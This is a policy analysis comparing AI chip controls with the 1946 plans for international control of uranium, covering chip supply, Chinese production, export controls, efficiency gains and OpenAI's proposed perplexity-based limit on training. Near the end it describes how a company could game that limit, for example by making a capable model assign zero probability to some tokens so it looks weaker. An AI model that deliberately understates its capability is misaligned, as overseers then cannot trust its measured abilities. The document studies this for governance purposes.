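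The second step looks stronger than its 1946 counterpart. Both Belfield and Sastry et al. point out that each of the "dual-use" goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some stages of chip production have only one company. However, those goods are mostly industrial equipment and materials with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The comparison therefore shows that chipmaking equipment has fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment, but not how chips compare with uranium ore, which the 1946 argument treated as scarce.

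The third step is reasonable for factories but less so for chips that have already left them. Unlike a uranium deposit, a chip can be carried across a border in a suitcase. Existing chips resemble the past production that worried the Atomic Energy Commission's analysts in the 1950s, because a country could hide them before inspectors arrived. Barnett and colleagues thought a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even if governments left existing chips alone. Four months later, the three researchers and a fourth included existing chips in their draft agreement.

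The fifth step returns to the consultants' "red light", which works best under a moratorium. If nobody may make advanced chips, a working factory for them is a violation, and inspectors do not have to ask what the chips are for. A data centre is harder to judge because it has a lawful reason to exist, like the fertiliser works that could conceal uranium recovery. The same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell the difference.

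### Material or machine?

A chip has no exact counterpart in the nuclear industry. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues' main diagram sets chipmaking beside mining and AI training beside enrichment, which puts chips in the place of mined uranium. But they add in a footnote that a chip is really the place where the processing happens, so one chip is like one centrifuge and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. The rest of the supply chain then lines up differently too:

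| In AI | If chips are like uranium | If chips are like centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | Mining equipment | Machine tool for making centrifuge parts |
| Chip factory | Mine | Centrifuge factory |
| Chip | Mined uranium | Centrifuge |
| Data centre | Enrichment plant | Enrichment plant |
| Training data | No counterpart | Uranium |
| Trained model | Enriched uranium | Enriched uranium |

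AI chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium. Reactors and bombs use up their uranium, but a chip can train many models, just as a centrifuge can enrich many batches. Chips and centrifuges are also precision products that few organisations know how to make. This weakens the parallel with the uranium discoveries of the 1950s, because prospectors may find ore by chance, while a chip factory has to be built. Pakistan and Iran might be more relevant precedents, since both built centrifuges despite other countries' efforts to stop them.

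The scarcity of chips also has a different cause. Companies and governments built the present supply chain over decades, which Belfield estimates cost trillions of dollars. Other governments can try to build their own, and how long that would take depends on engineering and money, not geology. Scher and colleagues warn that the bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes.

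Chips also become obsolete, whereas uranium lasts practically for ever. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because each generation is out of date within months or years and a company that stops buying falls behind. Obsolescence makes the threat to withhold chips more powerful, but only while somebody keeps making better ones. Under a moratorium, the newest existing chips would remain the best in the world until they wore out. Under a fixed limit on training, old chips would still be dangerous, because they could do the same prohibited calculation, only more slowly.

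Manufacturers can build controls into a chip, which nobody can do with ore. Each chip can carry its own identifier and, with suitable features, help prove where it is. An inspector sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that chips switch themselves off if they are moved to a forbidden place or lose their authorisation, and they think changes to the chips' built-in software would be enough. Barnett and colleagues were much less optimistic in 2025. They rated hardware location tracking "low" in technical readiness, the grade they gave to measures without a working prototype.

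Without such features, chips are harder to track than uranium. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. Inspectors also cannot use radiation to check what they are told, as they do with nuclear material.

The most troublesome difference is that a trained model can be copied without repeating the training, whereas every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who gets a copy can run it with far less compute than it took to train. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Chip controls can therefore prevent or delay a dangerous model, but they do much less once its weights are public. They might still limit how many copies people can run at once.

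### What researchers get from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them note large differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and much of it is software. Governments also do not agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Several works therefore advise against simply copying the IAEA.

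Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, because most of its uses do not require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to avoid approaches that failed, and to discuss ambitious proposals more easily, with the 1946 plan as one of Hatz's examples of this last use. On this view, even a bad analogy can be valuable if someone works out where it fails. This argument is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to any particular chip agreement.

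The lessons Hatz reports from the Baruch Plan are mainly political. In one of the works reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Soviet rejection of the plan that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely than one that included it, and China would have good reason to consider such an agency unfair for the same reason. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by making China and the United States the founding members of the council that would govern the agreement they propose.

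## How long advanced chips will stay hard to make

China is the country most likely to end the scarcity these proposals depend on. It has money, engineers and, because of American export controls, a strong reason to make its own AI chips. Evidence from 2026 suggests it will stay far behind the leading producers until at least 2030. But a country can be far behind and still have enough compute to train a model that would have been among the world's best two years earlier, so whether chips are scarce enough depends on the purpose of the agreement.

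### China's chip production in 2026

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. In a 2026 report on the company, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them this year, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same arithmetic. By that measure Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

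Lithography explains part of the gap. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns with older machines in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. That forecast is less certain than the production figures, since one good prototype could change it.

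Yield, the share of chips that work, is a further problem. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If there are D defects per square millimetre, the share of good chips with area A is about e^(−DA). In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 percent for phone chips of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12 percent for chips of 800. Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking the two pieces of silicon in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. At the same defect rate, that would roughly double the yield of each piece, from 18 to 35 percent.

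High-bandwidth memory is now the tightest limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. At the end of 2025, CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was starting production of only about 5,000 wafers of it a month. Analysts expect 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Meanwhile, half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that suits only some AI work.

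| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | No estimate |

Even the optimistic figure for 2030 is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. But the result depends somewhat on the unit. Measured by how fast chips can read their memory, Huawei's share in 2028 is 3.2 percent instead of 1 percent.

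Huawei hopes to get around the lithography problem by stacking one layer of circuits on another. It plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030 and aims to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. Stacking lowers yields, because both layers have to work. If 70 percent of layers were good, about half the stacks would work, but at 12 percent only about one in a hundred would. However, the export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Of the developments in chipmaking, this one most resembles the uranium surprises, because it could produce dense chips without advanced lithography, the chokepoint that gets the most attention.

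Comparisons with Nvidia also give shares without absolute amounts, as Groves's letter of 1945 did for the world's uranium. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but it is about the size of the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list in August 2024. If each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations a second, Horinger could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about 14 hours. It would take longer in practice because Huawei's software leaves more of the chips' capacity idle, but a few days would hardly matter.

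### Whether export controls delay China or hurry it along

Export controls have reduced the compute available to China so far. They restrict lithography machines and memory, the two things Huawei most needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that U.S. exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more compute than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain, as well as trade data suggesting that some restricted chips reach China anyway.

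There is also some evidence for the opposite effect. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

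Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Chinese companies are also buying the equipment they can still get. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

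The controls may affect Chinese chipmakers somewhat as the Atomic Energy Commission's guaranteed prices affected prospectors, because in both cases anyone who can produce the goods is sure of a buyer. The guaranteed prices brought in new American ore within a few years, but Huawei expects to need until 2030 just to put stacked circuits into an AI chip.

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, so the evidence cannot settle the question. The controls seem most likely to have cut China's output of advanced chips for several years and made China more determined to do without foreign suppliers afterwards. A plan that has to work until 2040 has to account for that determination, though one that has to work only until 2030 can mostly ignore it.

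### Falling prices and the frontier

Controls on chips could fail without anyone building another factory if a given level of AI needs less compute every year. The price of using AI is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

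That example is a 750-fold fall, while the average rate would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, and a second that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. The fall itself is not in doubt, but an agreement should not rely on a particular rate.

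These are prices for using a finished model, so they are weak evidence of how much compute it took to train. A small model may be cheap to run because its developer first trained a large model, at great expense, and then used the large model's answers to train the small one. Prices can also fall because chips improve or companies accept lower profits.

Training has also become more efficient. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training at 10^24 operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. The 16 H100s that their draft agreement leaves outside monitored sites could then train such a model in nine days, compared with two years now.

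Leading developers, however, keep pursuing more capable systems. If methods become three times as efficient and a developer also triples its compute, it can do the equivalent of nine times as much training. A rival with a tenth of the chips gets the same benefit from better methods, so it remains a factor of ten behind. Spending at the frontier therefore rises even as AI gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the American developer Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

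Efficiency gains do little harm to an agreement meant to stop one country from pulling ahead, since that contest takes place at the frontier, but they do great harm to an agreement meant to keep a fixed ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, out of everyone's hands. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. This was less of a problem for uranium controls, because the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall by 90% every year or two.

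Training across dispersed sites takes at least as many chips as training in one place, but the chips are harder to find. If Horinger's 170 megawatts were spread over 40 cities, each site would draw about 4 megawatts and look much like any other data centre.

Distance makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and chips training the same model normally exchange results constantly. Developers can reduce the problem by letting each site train for a while before it shares its results. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese test network that links 40 cities and is claimed to reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the figure does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model this way, but an agreement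 should probably assume that someone will.

### Chips already sold

The stock of chips is growing so quickly that each year of delay makes a register much harder to compile. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's total in January at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone was on course to add 23 million more during the year.

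Rapid growth helps an agreement that allows production to continue, because the chips that governments failed to register become a small share of the total. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year always accounts for about 60 percent of everything ever sold. Governments that registered only new chips would cover 60 percent of the total after one year, 84 percent after two and 94 percent after three.

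Under a moratorium on chip production, the missing chips would keep their share of the total until they wore out. If inspectors failed to find 0.1 percent of 15 million H100-equivalents, the missing 15,000 would be enough for fifteen clusters that could each reach the prohibited level in under two weeks. As with uranium on the Rand, a small error in a very large total could hide enough for a violation.

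Measuring a stock of chips by its arithmetic capacity can also understate what it can do. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and connections, which matter more for running a model than for raw arithmetic. A register in H100-equivalents would leave out much of this growth, just as a count of rich ore left out the uranium in phosphate rock.

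### The case for a temporary chokepoint

Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply that making advanced chips is harder than finding uranium. Prospectors sometimes found uranium by chance, whereas a chipmaker has to assemble the machines, materials, software and thousands of experienced workers, then improve the process for years until enough of the chips work. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to still trail Nvidia's by three to four years in 2030, even though Huawei has had government support, eager customers and several years of urgent need.

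The end of chip scarcity should also be easier to predict than the end of uranium scarcity was. Analysts can count the wafers CXMT plans to process, and satellites can photograph a factory while it is under construction. Geologists could not have made a comparable forecast for the Erzgebirge in 1946, because nobody had searched most of its veins for uranium. Chip forecasts may well be wrong, but someone who checks them every year is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 90.

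The chokepoint can be useful even if it does not last. Barnard and colleagues expected the American advantage in raw materials to fade, and they wanted arrangements that would hold for a decade or two and could change later. Similarly, while a few countries still control the supply of advanced chips, they could compile a register, train inspectors and persuade other governments to join an agreement. The agreement would then already exist when new producers appeared, and they might find it worth joining.

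This is a strong argument for starting early, but it assumes that governments will reach agreement before the chokepoint weakens. The 1946 talks on atomic energy collapsed without agreement in less than four years, soon after the first Soviet bomb test. If Chinese stacking or lithography begins to work around 2030 or 2031, governments have four or five years from now, not much longer than the 1946 negotiators had.

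Temporary scarcity also gives the two sides opposite reasons to delay. The country with the lead is tempted to ask for too much, as Baruch did, and the country behind may prefer to wait until it can negotiate as an equal. China would give up more by agreeing to production limits in 2027, when it makes a few percent of the world's AI compute, than in 2032, if it makes a fifth by then. Supplier countries would have to make up the difference, for example with chips or a share in running the agreement.

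Chip controls can probably keep advanced clusters away from terrorists and small states well beyond 2030, because none of them will build a chip industry. The controls can slow China until about 2030. They cannot support a worldwide moratorium without China's agreement, because China already makes enough chips to train dangerous models if the danger begins near the level Scher and colleagues chose.

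### Lessons for an AI agreement

The best-known study of 1946 among people who work on AI is Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which covers 1944 to 1951. They conclude that radical control schemes can win wide support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. They expect secrecy to be important and perhaps harmful. They think public opinion can push governments towards cooperation, though it is often poorly informed and open to manipulation. They also think technical experts can have great influence if they understand politics, and that policy will probably look more like muddling through than grand strategy.

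None of those main conclusions is about forecasts of scarcity, so the suggestions below are inferences from the history of uranium. However, Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about secrecy supports the suggestion about publishing estimates.

An agreement that relies on chips being scarce should say when that assumption expires. The consultants' 1946 sentence on uranium geology did not specify a period, price or buyer, so nobody could tell when it had stopped being true. A drafter today could write that the agreement assumes non-members will produce less than a tenth of the world's AI compute until the end of 2030, and that the assumption lapses then unless members renew it. The clause should also state an absolute amount of compute, since a tenth of a rapidly growing total may be large.

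Members should pay for at least two surveys of supply by teams that do not answer to them or to the chip companies. Two American surveys of the Colorado Plateau differed by a factor of five, which showed how little anyone could rely on either. Much of what the public knows about Chinese production in 2026 comes from a few private research groups that depend partly on each other's figures. Epoch AI, for example, takes its wafer counts from SemiAnalysis. It also calls its own estimate of diverted memory highly speculative.

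The surveyors' method matters as much as their independence. The Rand survey did well because it measured ore at working mills instead of relying on old reports. For chips, this would mean visiting factories, checking records of equipment sales, studying satellite pictures and testing chips on the market. The surveyors should also have a budget for looking where nobody expects to find anything, starting with stacked circuits and unfamiliar kinds of processor.

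The estimates should be public. Wartime secrecy kept the phosphate figures from Brodie and kept Bain's paper out of print until the negotiations were over. Some details, such as a list of unguarded data centres, would help a government evade the controls, but national totals are much less sensitive. Chipmakers already know their product is valuable, so publication would not set off a rush like the one that uranium prices set off in 1948.

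Revision needs triggers, because institutions rarely admit on their own initiative that a founding assumption has failed. The 1946 plan gave the Authority a right to return to a region in the light of new knowledge, but it set no figure that would oblige anyone to act. An AI agreement could require a review within six months if any of these things happened:

- A country outside the agreement produces more than a million H100-equivalents in a year.
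- A factory outside the agreement makes large stacked chips with a yield above 30 percent.
- The compute needed to reach a named capability falls to a tenth of what it was at signing.
- Surveyors find that more than 1 percent of registered chips are missing.

The numbers are only examples, and Huawei alone would probably meet the first before the end of the decade. Each trigger should lead to a specific step, such as a lower limit on training, more inspections or an offer of membership to the new producer.

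Above all, the agreement should include controls that would still work if chips became plentiful. On paper, the 1946 plan could have coped with the uranium discoveries because the Authority would also have run the enrichment plants. Governments could inspect large data centres, require developers to report training runs, protect model weights from theft and test AI models before release. These measures would cost more with more chips to monitor, but they would still work if a new supplier appeared.

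### Limits on capability instead of chips

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, another American developer, proposed a limit of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers promise not to train models beyond a certain level of ability until they can understand and monitor them well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

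Pachocki proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the main stage of training, a model learns to give a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

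The case for this yardstick is that new abilities have tended to appear as perplexity fell. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. The suggested milestone for passing the limit is an advance in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

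Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

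Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that freely available models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for a single rule.

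Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 1.54 and 1.11. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion if everyone used the same text.

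Gaming is harder to prevent. A company that wanted to avoid the limit would try to make its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which makes its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need access to the training data and methods to catch subtler ones.

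Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could keep improving their methods while they waited, without using them, and then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. Anyone who stole the improvements could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if an independent body judges compliance, and would favour it more if it also slowed research into training methods.

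A capability limit is attractive mainly because more efficient training does not weaken it. A company that reaches the limit with a tenth of the chips has still reached it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the testing organisation METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. The limit also does not depend on how many countries can make chips.

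A limit on perplexity depends on knowing who is training models, because an auditor can measure perplexity only with access to the model, which a secret project would not give. The limit is therefore like an inspector's check on the output of a declared mine, and is less simple than the consultants' "red light". Governments would still have to look for undeclared data centres, which is easier while only a few factories make advanced chips.
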